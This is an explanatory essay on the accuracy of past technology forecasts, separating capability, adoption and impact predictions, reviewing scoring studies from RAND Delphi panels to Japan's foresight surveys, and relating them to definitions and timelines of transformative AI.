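# Forecasting what technology can do and forecasting its adoption and impact: the historical record and transformative AI

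## Three kinds of technology forecast

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what new machines and methods will be able to do, who will use them and what will change as a result. Governments commission forecasts to plan research and defence, and firms use them to choose investments. Futurists, the writers and scholars who specialise in the subject, publish them for the public. Old forecasts have attracted new interest because some researchers now predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Although it is too early to check those predictions, past forecasts about aircraft, computers or nuclear power can be compared with what happened.

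The comparison goes wrong if it mixes different kinds of statement. A capability forecast gives a date by which a technology will be able to do a specified thing. An adoption forecast gives a date by which a given number of people or firms will use it, or will use it to a given degree. An impact forecast predicts its effect on output, jobs, institutions or daily life. Feasibility is a weaker notion than capability because it has no date. It means only that engineers can build a working version at all, regardless of cost or demand.

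### Electric power in American factories

The dates can be far apart, as they were for electricity. In September 1882, Thomas Edison's company opened the Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan and began supplying current to nearby customers. A prediction in 1880 that a central station would serve a city district within five years would have been a correct capability forecast.

Adoption took much longer. Electric motors supplied only about a twentieth of the mechanical power in American factories at the turn of the century, and their share passed one half around 1919. Half of American homes had electricity by about 1925. The measurable effect on the economy came later still, with unusually fast growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, some four decades after Pearl Street. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues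 (2026), cites historical work that puts the gap between first adoption and sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades.

A forecaster in the 1880s could have been right about any one of these dates and far off on the others. For example, a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts had adopted electric power but gained little from it.

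Diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users, usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then speeding up, then levelling off. Electricity's rise from a twentieth of factory power to half to nearly all is an example. A technology's adoption lag is the time between its first working form and some stated level of use. For factory electricity, the lag from Pearl Street to half of factory power was about 37 years. The starting date matters a lot, because the lag is nearly a century if counted from 1821, when Michael Faraday had a crude electric motor turning in his laboratory.

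A technology can also have an impact before it is widely used. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and changed the conduct of war the following month, when no other country had one.

### The claim about futurists

A common reading of the record is that forecasters did well at predicting what would work and poorly at predicting the rest. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI, summarized this view in *Futurism's Track Record*, a 2014 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He wrote that futurists had been "far more accurate about what will be technologically feasible" than the educated opinion of their day, provided their forecasts did not grossly violate known physics. But they were "often too optimistic about timelines" and showed "little ability to predict" a technology's long-term social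 consequences or which working prototypes would "make commercial sense, or be popular products".

Muehlhauser called these "impressions". He had tracked down many old predictions and read histories of invention, but he had not drawn a sample of predictions or scored their accuracy. He said a systematic survey would be nice but expensive.

The praise for futurists is also relative to what Muehlhauser called elite common sense, which he thought "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. A futurist could do much better than that and still often be wrong. For technologies whose feasibility remained undecided, he looked at how informed opinion had changed. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought that a machine with general intelligence was possible, but more did by 1980, and he counted this trend in favour of Alan Turing and against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Progress in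 AI since 2014 has strengthened that verdict, but he reached it by using opinion in place of a demonstrated result.

Readers of the post also questioned which predictions were counted. One complained that the worst failures were omissions, such as home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another answered that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" featured networked home computers, and a third replied that pulp magazines printed so much fiction that one could find a match for nearly any later invention. A fair test therefore needs a list of forecasts chosen without looking at the outcomes, and a way to count what the list left out.

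The blogger Dan Luu dissents outright. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his long, detailed analysis of past predictions, which concluded that futurists' record is quite bad overall. Muehlhauser went from relying on impressions to checking forecasts. At the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he began an investigation of long-range forecasts with *The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (Muehlhauser 2017).

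As it stands the claim is too loose to test, but it comes apart into pieces that evidence can reach.

One part of the claim is that judgements of feasibility were mostly right. One way to check this is to take the statements that something would work, ignore their dates, and see whether anyone has built it since. This test is generous, because defenders of a forecast without a date can always answer "not yet". A stricter test would also score statements that something was impossible, and would count a forecast as wrong if nobody had built the thing after a long wait.

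A separate claim about timing is that forecast dates came too early. This can be checked by subtracting the forecast date from the actual one, but both dates must refer to the same event. Suppose a forecaster in 1950 predicted that a machine would run in a laboratory by 1970, and it did. A later scorer who uses the date the machine reached the shops, 1990, will record a twenty-year error that the forecaster never made. Adoption lags alone can therefore make good capability forecasts look too early. If forecasts of first demonstrations were as far off as forecasts of widespread use, the supposed difference between capability and adoption forecasts would shrink. The check must also count cases where a technology arrived or spread sooner than expected.

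The remaining claim is that forecasters were simply wrong about effects. Muehlhauser's wording covers both the products people would buy (adoption) and the social consequences (impact), and forecasting one correctly does not guarantee forecasting the other correctly. One of his readers offered the airship as an example. The idea dated from the seventeenth century and a prototype flew in the middle of the nineteenth, so the believers were right that airships were feasible. But nearly everything that authors wrote about how airships would change war and travel turned out to be false. Forecasters can also fail when none of them mentions a large effect that later occurs.

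### What "transformative AI" means

If the common reading is right, it matters a lot whether a forecast about AI concerns an ability or an effect. The best-known target, "transformative AI", seems to be an effect. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, defines it roughly as any AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ...".

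Karnofsky thought this definition left much room for judgement, so he added a longer one, which an AI system can satisfy in any of several ways. It might be able to do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing another technology that eventually gets the main credit for such a transition. It might be able to perform, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people, "tasks that currently (in 2016) account for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide", or tasks that earn over half of the world's wages. Or it might itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons could be.

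The passage about jobs describes only ability and price. A system that could do the work at that price would qualify even if no employer had yet bought it. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected that whatever met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. That expectation is itself an impact forecast. He used the longer definition, which depends heavily on ability, when he gave at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

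Three years later his colleague Muehlhauser (2019) tried to correct a common misunderstanding that the term meant a much smaller change. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* plots six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show the size of change intended. On those measures the industrial revolution had a far larger effect than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. In a footnote he added that the impact need not have happened by the forecast date, as long as it was more or less "locked in" by then. The effects of the industrial revolution may have been locked in by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. On this reading, a forecast of transformative AI by 2036 could be correct even if the economic statistics for 2036 showed nothing remarkable, but nobody could confirm the forecast until much later.

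Growth rates are easier to measure. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, studied the chance that gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, would grow by more than 30 per cent in a year. According to the report, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of AI timelines, used the term transformative AI to mean AI "which drives Gross World Product (GWP) to grow at ~20-30% per ...", about ten times the present rate. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30 per cent doubles in less than three. Cotra assumed that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable, so her threshold describes how the technology would affect growth once fully adopted and leaves open how long adoption would take.

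Some economists use a much lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines the term by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the definition, transformative AI raises TFP growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". In the United States TFP has grown by very roughly 1 per cent a year in recent decades, so the threshold there would be about 3 to 5 per cent. Growth that fast would be an extraordinary boom by modern standards, but it could still fall far short of Cotra's figure. Two forecasters with the same view of the future could therefore give dates decades apart for "transformative AI". Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone compared four earlier definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial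 Intelligence* (2019) and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.

Other milestones were defined by ability from the start. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several meanings. One, which Sarma and colleagues trace to OpenAI's charter, is systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, has meant AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Under a stricter definition, it means machines that outperform people at every task. The same surveys also cover the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable.

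In practice, people who care about impact often forecast an ability and infer the rest. Karnofsky's later post *Forecasting Transformative AI* concentrated on systems able to "automate all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". Economists have done something similar. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume that such AI existed and work out the consequences. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* described such AI by its ability, as the "country of geniuses in a data center" imagined by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. One contributor, Benjamin Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Anyone who infers the date of the impact from the date of the ability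 has to address each of these possible limits.

### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues deal with the confusion by putting the events in sequence. "Capability existence" is when an AI system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is when those abilities are "integrated into widely used products or workflows", before broad social effects appear. "Societal transformation onset" is when they "begin measurably affecting productivity, labor markets, national security, or geopolitical dynamics" on a significant scale. These stages correspond closely to capability, adoption and impact forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

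The sequence doesn't show how long the gaps between stages will be, and Sarma and colleagues warn against simply assuming they will last decades, as they did for electricity. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI might also help speed up its own deployment. The stages also don't have to advance at the same rate. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* rates capability, adoption and job displacement on separate axes, and in one scenario displacement is considerable although capability is comparatively weak.

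Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition.

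## Studies that scored large sets of past forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the most direct test of the common reading and one of the oldest. Wise compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what later happened. Consistent with the common reading, Wise found that predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

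Wise's other results fit it less well. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of technical change must have done better than that, because the predictions of effects lowered the average, but the gap between the two could be small even though it was statistically significant. Wise also scored leniently, since he was writing some 36 years after the last of the predictions and still gave credit to any that seemed to be coming true.

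People with general technical knowledge were at most slightly more accurate than others, and specialists had no advantage in their own fields. This is some evidence against the idea that futurists had a real grasp of feasibility, because someone who knows the engineering of a field should be better than an outsider at judging what will work in it. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. If educated opinion had massively underestimated what was coming, as Muehlhauser thought, predictions of no change should have done worse, although some of them may have been about society rather than technology.

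### The hundred innovations of 1967

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities rate every item independently.

Judges rated each prediction on a five-point scale: 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had come true, 3 ("Not Yet") for one that might still come true, 4 ("Oops") for one that was just wrong, and 5 ("What?") for one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the ratings for each item and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the items met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology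 Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

That threshold is fairly strict. If five judges said "Okay" and three said "Not Yet", the average would be about 2.4 and the item would fail, although most of the panel thought it had happened. The scale also has no grade for something that worked but that hardly anyone wanted.

The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication (both worldwide and local), pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and multiple applications of lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence. These extremes don't fit the common reading, because one of the best-rated items, pervasive business use of computers, is an adoption forecast, and two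 of the worst, the hibernation items, are forecasts only of a capability.

Albright's scale did not separate technologies that never worked from those that worked but found few users, though the history of many items is clear enough to do so. Nobody learned to put people into hibernation for either length of time on the list, or produced the programmed dreams it also included. Missile defence also belongs among the technologies that never worked if "inexpensive" is part of the forecast. The United States opened a site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months.

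Other items did work. In 1962 the United States used a nuclear explosive to dig a crater nearly 400 metres wide, as a trial for building harbours and canals, but abandoned the programme in the 1970s. One-man flying platforms flew in the 1950s, and Jacques Cousteau's divers lived on the seabed for a month in 1963, yet by 2000 nobody commuted by platform or lived in an undersea colony. Supersonic airliners and video telephones both went into commercial service in the 1970s but attracted few customers. In 1993 a Russian spacecraft tested an artificial moon, a mirror that swept a faint patch of sunlight across Europe at night. Recoverable boosters for cheap space launches arrived late, with SpaceX first landing one from an orbital flight in 2015.

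Of these eleven items, four failed on feasibility, six on adoption and one on timing. The selection favours items with a clear history, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the list. Three of the six adoption failures (nuclear excavation, flying platforms and living under the sea) involved things that someone had already demonstrated by 1967. Kahn and Wiener get little credit for being right that these technologies would work, because the open question was whether anyone would use them.

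A hit rate of 45 per cent is poor for forecasts labelled "very likely". Kahn and Wiener wrote that responsible opinion gave each item a great likelihood of arriving by 2000 and that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to come true. He cites as evidence a list of 25 "less likely" possibilities in the same book, which Kahn and Wiener compared to even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from about 17 to 83 per cent, so each of the 100 likelier innovations should have had a probability above 83 per cent.

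On a milder reading, they thought that most items had a 65 to 90 per cent chance, which still implies roughly 60 hits or more. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. The list gives little evidence that forecasters have a reliable sense of what will work.

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields, such as materials, aerospace, defence and lifestyle. About 80 per cent were correct in computers and communication, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. He attributed the difference to sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967. The successes in computers and communication included widespread business computing as well as new devices, so Kahn and Wiener seem to have predicted both capability and adoption correctly where a steady trend governed them.

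### Military technology scored on readiness

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, US Army researchers Kott and Perconti (2018) provide a purer test of capability forecasts. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. From five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, they extracted 81 statements about ground warfare technology. A typical one is that swarms of armed drones will be able to destroy many ground targets.

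Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, at least four for each statement. They gave a score of 1 if someone in any technologically advanced country had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into service, even experimentally. They could also give partial scores, though most were 0 or 1. Where assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

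Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption because armies often wait for a war before they buy new weapons in quantity, so the number in service shows little about the state of the technology. They left out impact because it is often impossible to observe without a sizeable conflict. They also set aside their sources' predictions about how armies would fight in 2020, although many of these struck them as "exceptionally prescient". The study is therefore good evidence that these forecasters could predict capabilities, but it provides no evidence that they were worse at predicting effects, and Kott and Perconti's praise for the predictions they set aside suggests they may not have been.

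The score of 0.76 needs some discounting. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, and some of those they kept were easy. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. That forecast came from sources published in 1991 and 1997, but the V-22 tilt-rotor had been flying since 1989. Most assessors gave it only half a mark. The assessors worked for an organisation that develops such technology, and armies can make a forecast come true by funding the technology. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti turned hedged forecasts into plain assertions, which counted against the forecasters, and they published two years before the forecasts' deadline.

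They also tried a more generous count, in which a statement succeeded if it pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still active, even if nobody had built what it described. At least 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 per cent, met this standard.

The subject of a forecast made a large difference here too. The 38 statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this wide would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0044 if half-true statements count as hits, 0.035 if they count as misses). Statements about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. That group contained two pairs of contradictory statements, on laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, so at least two of its nine statements had to be wrong. Even so, the divide between information and physical technology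 matches Albright's, and it may matter as much as the divide between capability and adoption.

### Whether the event happened, and when

Other reviews of past forecasts have reported much lower success rates. Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* reports that only about 20 per cent of technological forecasts were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, although much of the book describes notable failures. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Kott and Perconti give that study's success rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for longer ones.

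Much of the gap between 14 per cent and 0.76 could come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020 has a length of 24 years, so the event had to occur between about 2013 and 2027. If the weapon entered service in 2005, Fye and colleagues would record a failure, while Kott and Perconti would record a full success.

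Muehlhauser later commissioned the same research group to do a larger study for Open Philanthropy, using the same 30 per cent rule. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, NASA studies and United Nations projections. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, and they covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Researchers could check 435 of them, and 152 (35 per cent) were successes. Unlike in the earlier study, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as those for ten. The rule helps long forecasts, though, because it allows an error of nine years either way at thirty years and only three at ten.

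Mullins also recorded whether each event had happened at all, so errors of timing can be separated from forecasts of things that didn't happen. Of the 435 events, 248 had happened, counting twelve extreme outliers that Mullins dropped from the statistical tests. About a third of the failed forecasts (96) named a real event but missed its date by too much. The other 187 named something that had not happened as described.

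These totals mix forecasts about technology with forecasts about population and economic growth, so they don't measure how well forecasters judged feasibility. A group of 61 expert forecasts comes closer, because nearly all were from a 1964 RAND survey that dealt largely with science, automation, space and weapons. Mullins's researchers found that only 22 of the 61 predicted events had occurred after more than half a century. Some of the forecasts were loosely worded, but a rate that low is hard to reconcile with good judgement about what would work.

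Mullins concluded that forecast dates were equally likely to be too early or too late. This seems to contradict Muehlhauser's impression that futurists' dates come too soon, but Mullins's calculation covers only events that happened. It leaves out forecasts whose events still haven't happened, which may be the most over-optimistic of all. Among the expert forecasts, the events that did occur came on average about six years before the predicted date (outliers aside), which would suggest the experts were too cautious, but nearly two thirds of the events they forecast had not occurred.

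Some events may also seem to have arrived early only because the forecasts were misread. The 1964 RAND survey predicted a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942, so the experts presumably meant something else. In five of the twelve outliers, the event is recorded as happening before the forecast was made.

Mullins's figures by subject are weak evidence for the common reading. Technology forecasts succeeded in 47 of 128 cases (37 per cent) and economic forecasts in 17 of 91 (19 per cent), the lowest rate of any subject. But a forecast of a country's economic growth is rarely a forecast of how a technology will affect it. Mullins excluded causal forecasts, those of the form "because of X, Y will happen", as impossible to verify, and impact forecasts usually take that form. More than half of the economic forecasts also came from scenario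 exercises, which did worse than trend extrapolation overall.

Even the comparison with chance is doubtful. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method beat it. But the expert forecasts succeeded only 17 per cent of the time in the trimmed data. The statistical test had failed to show that they were worse than guessing, which does not mean that they were better. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, wrote that he did not find the random-guess models in either study convincing.

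### How scoring can create the gap

Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 counts as correct, but a forecast that they would be common by then does not.

Some of the gap in accuracy between capability and adoption forecasts follows from logic alone. A technology has to exist before it can be common, so "it will exist by 2010" is true whenever "it will be common by 2010" is true, and sometimes when it is false. If 60 out of 100 proposed technologies exist by some date and 20 are in wide use, someone who blindly predicts that all 100 will exist scores 60 per cent, while someone who blindly predicts that all 100 will be in wide use scores 20 per cent. Neither knows anything about technology, yet their scores differ in the way that is commonly attributed to skill at judging feasibility.

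Measuring skill requires checking whether forecasters could tell the 60 from the other 40, and the 20 from the other 80. That takes either stated probabilities or forecasts that things will not happen. Mullins counted no negative forecasts in the data set. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters usually either gave no degree of confidence or used words like "possibly" and "likely". He also found almost no baselines for judging how hard the forecasts had been, such as polls of educated people taken at the time.

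Wording also makes adoption forecasts hard to score, because adoption is a matter of degree. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast becomes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins used a fixed dictionary for such terms, in which "significant" growth is more than 15 per cent and "substantial" growth more than 30. This makes the scoring consistent, but the forecaster may have meant something different.

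Vagueness can sometimes help a forecaster, because a generous judge may count a loose statement as correct. Capability forecasts can be vague too, and Muehlhauser's examples include "reliable weather forecasts" and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", both from 1964. Some forecasts of use are precise, such as one from 1977 that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A fair comparison would need equally precise capability and adoption forecasts about the same technologies, and none of these studies made one.

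There is the least evidence on how accurate predictions of effects are. Kott and Perconti recommend that future studies score readiness, because it is easier and more objective to judge than adoption or impact. That is sensible for managing a research budget, but it leaves the forecasts of adoption and impact at issue in the common reading mostly unscored. Wise remains the main source for the claim that effects are harder to predict.

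None of these hit rates accounts for omissions, the developments that forecasters failed to predict. One of Muehlhauser's readers thought omissions were the worst failures. Kott and Perconti call them "just as serious" as false alarms but leave them for future research.

Two smaller studies that Kott and Perconti review give some reason to doubt that adoption and social change are especially hard to foresee. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) had proved right, close to the score for military hardware. Random guessing would have got about nine right, so this is a modest success on a small sample.

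TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, predicts the year in which a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. Its validation studies found that forecasts made ten years ahead had an average error of about three years in one direction and one year in the other. That accuracy would be impressive even for predictions of a first prototype. But the assessors apparently relied on expert opinion, rather than sales or usage figures, to decide when a technology had reached 30 per cent.

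## Expert panels asked for dates

Nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts that Mullins checked came from a single experiment at RAND, an American research organisation, in 1963 and 1964. Its organisers used the Delphi method, in which researchers ask a group of experts the same questions at least twice and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts do not meet, and their answers stay anonymous. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, wanted to avoid the problems of committees, where people give in to a clever speaker, go along with the majority or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

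Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, typically with 14 or 15 replies per round.

The science panel began by listing inventions and discoveries that its members thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second round, each expert gave the probability that an item would become reality in each of a series of periods. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance. The median of those years became the panel's forecast. They also reported the quartiles, which mark the range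 of the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. In later rounds, they told the panel what its members currently thought, asked dissenters for their reasons and shared those reasons with everyone else.

Because the dates stand for even odds, about half of the events would happen after their median dates even if a panel had perfect judgement. A scorer should therefore compare the share that happened by their median dates with 50 per cent, not 100. Mullins counted 22 successes, which is below 50 per cent even though most of the median dates were long past.

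### How wording moved the dates

In the second round, the science panel's median date for drugs that control personality was 2050. Gordon and Helmer then reworded the item to specify widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, and the median fell to 2000. For the last round they added that alcohol did not count, and the median fell to 1983, so this adoption forecast moved by 67 years in a few months. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had helped to narrow the range of answers, but they couldn't say whether it also explained the change in the median, partly because the panel's membership had changed between rounds.

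For the chemical correction of hereditary defects, they instead told the panel to judge feasibility and "not necessarily acceptance". The median stayed at 2000 and the quartiles narrowed from 1989–2015 to 1990–2010. The final list of 31 breakthroughs included statements about feasibility, statements about adoption, and several about cost, such as "economically useful" desalination of sea water. A score for the whole list therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of capability forecasts alone.

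The experts seem to have found adoption harder to forecast than availability. Members of the population panel largely agreed about when birth control would be available, but disagreed much more about how far people would accept it.

The automation panel also made something close to an impact forecast. Almost all its members considered unemployment caused by automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought counter-measures would prevent severe disruption. They rated ten measures, from retraining to a shorter working week, for effectiveness, desirability and probability, and the three ratings were highly correlated. This pattern would appear if the experts were predicting what they hoped for, though governments may well be more likely to adopt measures that work.

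### Japan's national surveys

Japan has by far the longest series of Delphi surveys. Its government has run one about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly thirty years ahead. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run them since the fifth, published in 1992. The method has changed little. NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) invited experts to answer two rounds of questions on about 836 topics, with a horizon of 2055. Each topic is a short statement of a possible achievement, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and the experts estimate when it will happen.

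The first five surveys contained 4,320 topics, and each survey drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. At the end of 2009, twelve expert panels graded every topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70 per cent had been at least partly realised. This share was highest for topics on health, life science, safety and the environment, and lowest for those on transport and energy. A high share of information technology topics had been fully realised.

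Most of the topics in that 70 per cent were only partly realized. *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Tokyo research foundation, compiles the grades each survey received about twenty years after it was carried out. It also classifies the topics by how soon the experts had expected them and by whether they described widespread use.

| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics expected in the near term | Topics about widespread use |
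|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% | 19% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% | 25% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% | 26% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% | 27% |

The share of full successes fell with every survey, from 28 per cent to 10. Japan's experts were not necessarily getting worse at forecasting, because the mix of topics also changed. Yokoo found that near-term topics, those with early forecast dates, came true more often, and the later surveys had far fewer of them. The shares of near-term topics and full successes both fell from the second survey to the fifth. The first survey is an exception, because it had fewer near-term topics than the second but more full successes. The share of topics about widespread use explains less of the decline,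 since it peaked in the third survey while the share of full successes kept falling. The assessments also spanned twenty years, so the standards may have changed.

It is harder to decide how much credit a partial success deserves. The grade "partly realised" covered topics with several elements of which only some had come true, and topics that had come true on one reading but not on another. Some of the grades look very generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that arrived more than five years early, all of which the panels had graded as only partly realised. One was AI technology that mimics the thought processes of the brain, which the experts had expected in 2017. Another was that human effort would help to bring the earth's heat budget into balance, expected in 2016. It is unclear how much of that anyone had achieved by 2009.

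However, Yokoo notes that the share of full successes rises over time while the unrealised share stays at about 30 per cent, so at least some partial successes later became full ones. The organisers also included deliberately challenging topics, and sometimes rival technologies that could not all succeed, so no panel could have scored 100 per cent on such a list.

The Institute for Future Engineering's later *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2022) again found that about 70 per cent of topics had come true at least in part. Of its 1,596 topics, 1,065 were in the seventh survey (2001), 384 appeared only in the sixth (1997), and 147 were topics from the fifth that the 2009 panels had graded as not realised. The institute's researchers looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, sent doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts and had specialists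 settle the final grades. This is a better procedure than relying on a panel's judgement alone. Leaving out the 147 earlier failures makes little difference, because the rate for the other topics must lie between about 67 and 77 per cent, depending on how many of the 147 had since come true.

These surveys could in principle provide the fair comparison that the scoring studies lacked. Each topic's wording places it at one of four stages: scientific understanding, development, practical use or widespread use. If development topics came true far more often than widespread-use topics in the same field with similar forecast dates, that would strongly support the common reading. However, the 2022 summary gives only the overall rate, and the grading tends to hide the difference. The institute's earlier study found widespread-use topics hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, and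 assessors often settled on "partly realised". A product that works but has reached only a tenth of the expected users may get the same grade as a laboratory technique that does half of what the experts forecast, and a headline figure that includes partial successes counts both as hits.

Some adoption forecasts succeeded. In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide system for booking transport and hotels by 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1992 they expected a system for searching and viewing pictures and films from an electronic library to be in widespread use by 2005, the year YouTube launched. The experts foresaw many of the services that people now use the internet for, although none of the early surveys used the word "internet".

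### Why topics failed

The 2009 panels also recorded why each unrealised topic had failed, choosing from technical difficulty, social problems, cost, the arrival of a rival technology and little need. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health care it was a reason for more than 75 per cent of the failures in all five surveys. Examples include an HIV vaccine, which the fifth survey forecast for 2003, and a treatment to stop cancers from spreading, forecast for 2007. Outside medicine, technical difficulty also held back the use of room-temperature superconductors in industrial products, forecast for 2008.

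Cost was a major obstacle, and sometimes the most common one, in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology. The experts had expected economic mining of deep-sea minerals by 2006 and a new type of coal-gasification power plant by 2005. In communications, rival technologies caused about 30 per cent of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, *Have the Technologies in Past Forecasting Surveys Been Realised?* (2010). (The English version omits the restriction to communications, which makes the figure look general.) The forecasts that failed because of rival technologies included a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, which the experts had forecast for 2004, and an optical memory card for electronic books.

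Social problems blocked the disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste, which had been forecast for 2009, and kept organ transplants in Japan below European and American levels. Programming by voice did not come into practical use by 1996. The experts had expected electronic newspapers sent over scrambled broadcast channels to be common by 2001, but few people wanted them. The recorded reason in both cases was a lack of need. Topics that failed for this reason had usually received low ratings for importance at the time, so the experts had some sense that demand would be weak.

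In the Japanese surveys, the most frequent problem was that the technology didn't work, or didn't work well enough, so many of the failed forecasts were wrong about what the technology could do. This counts against the claim that forecasters mostly judged the technology correctly and were wrong mainly about its users.

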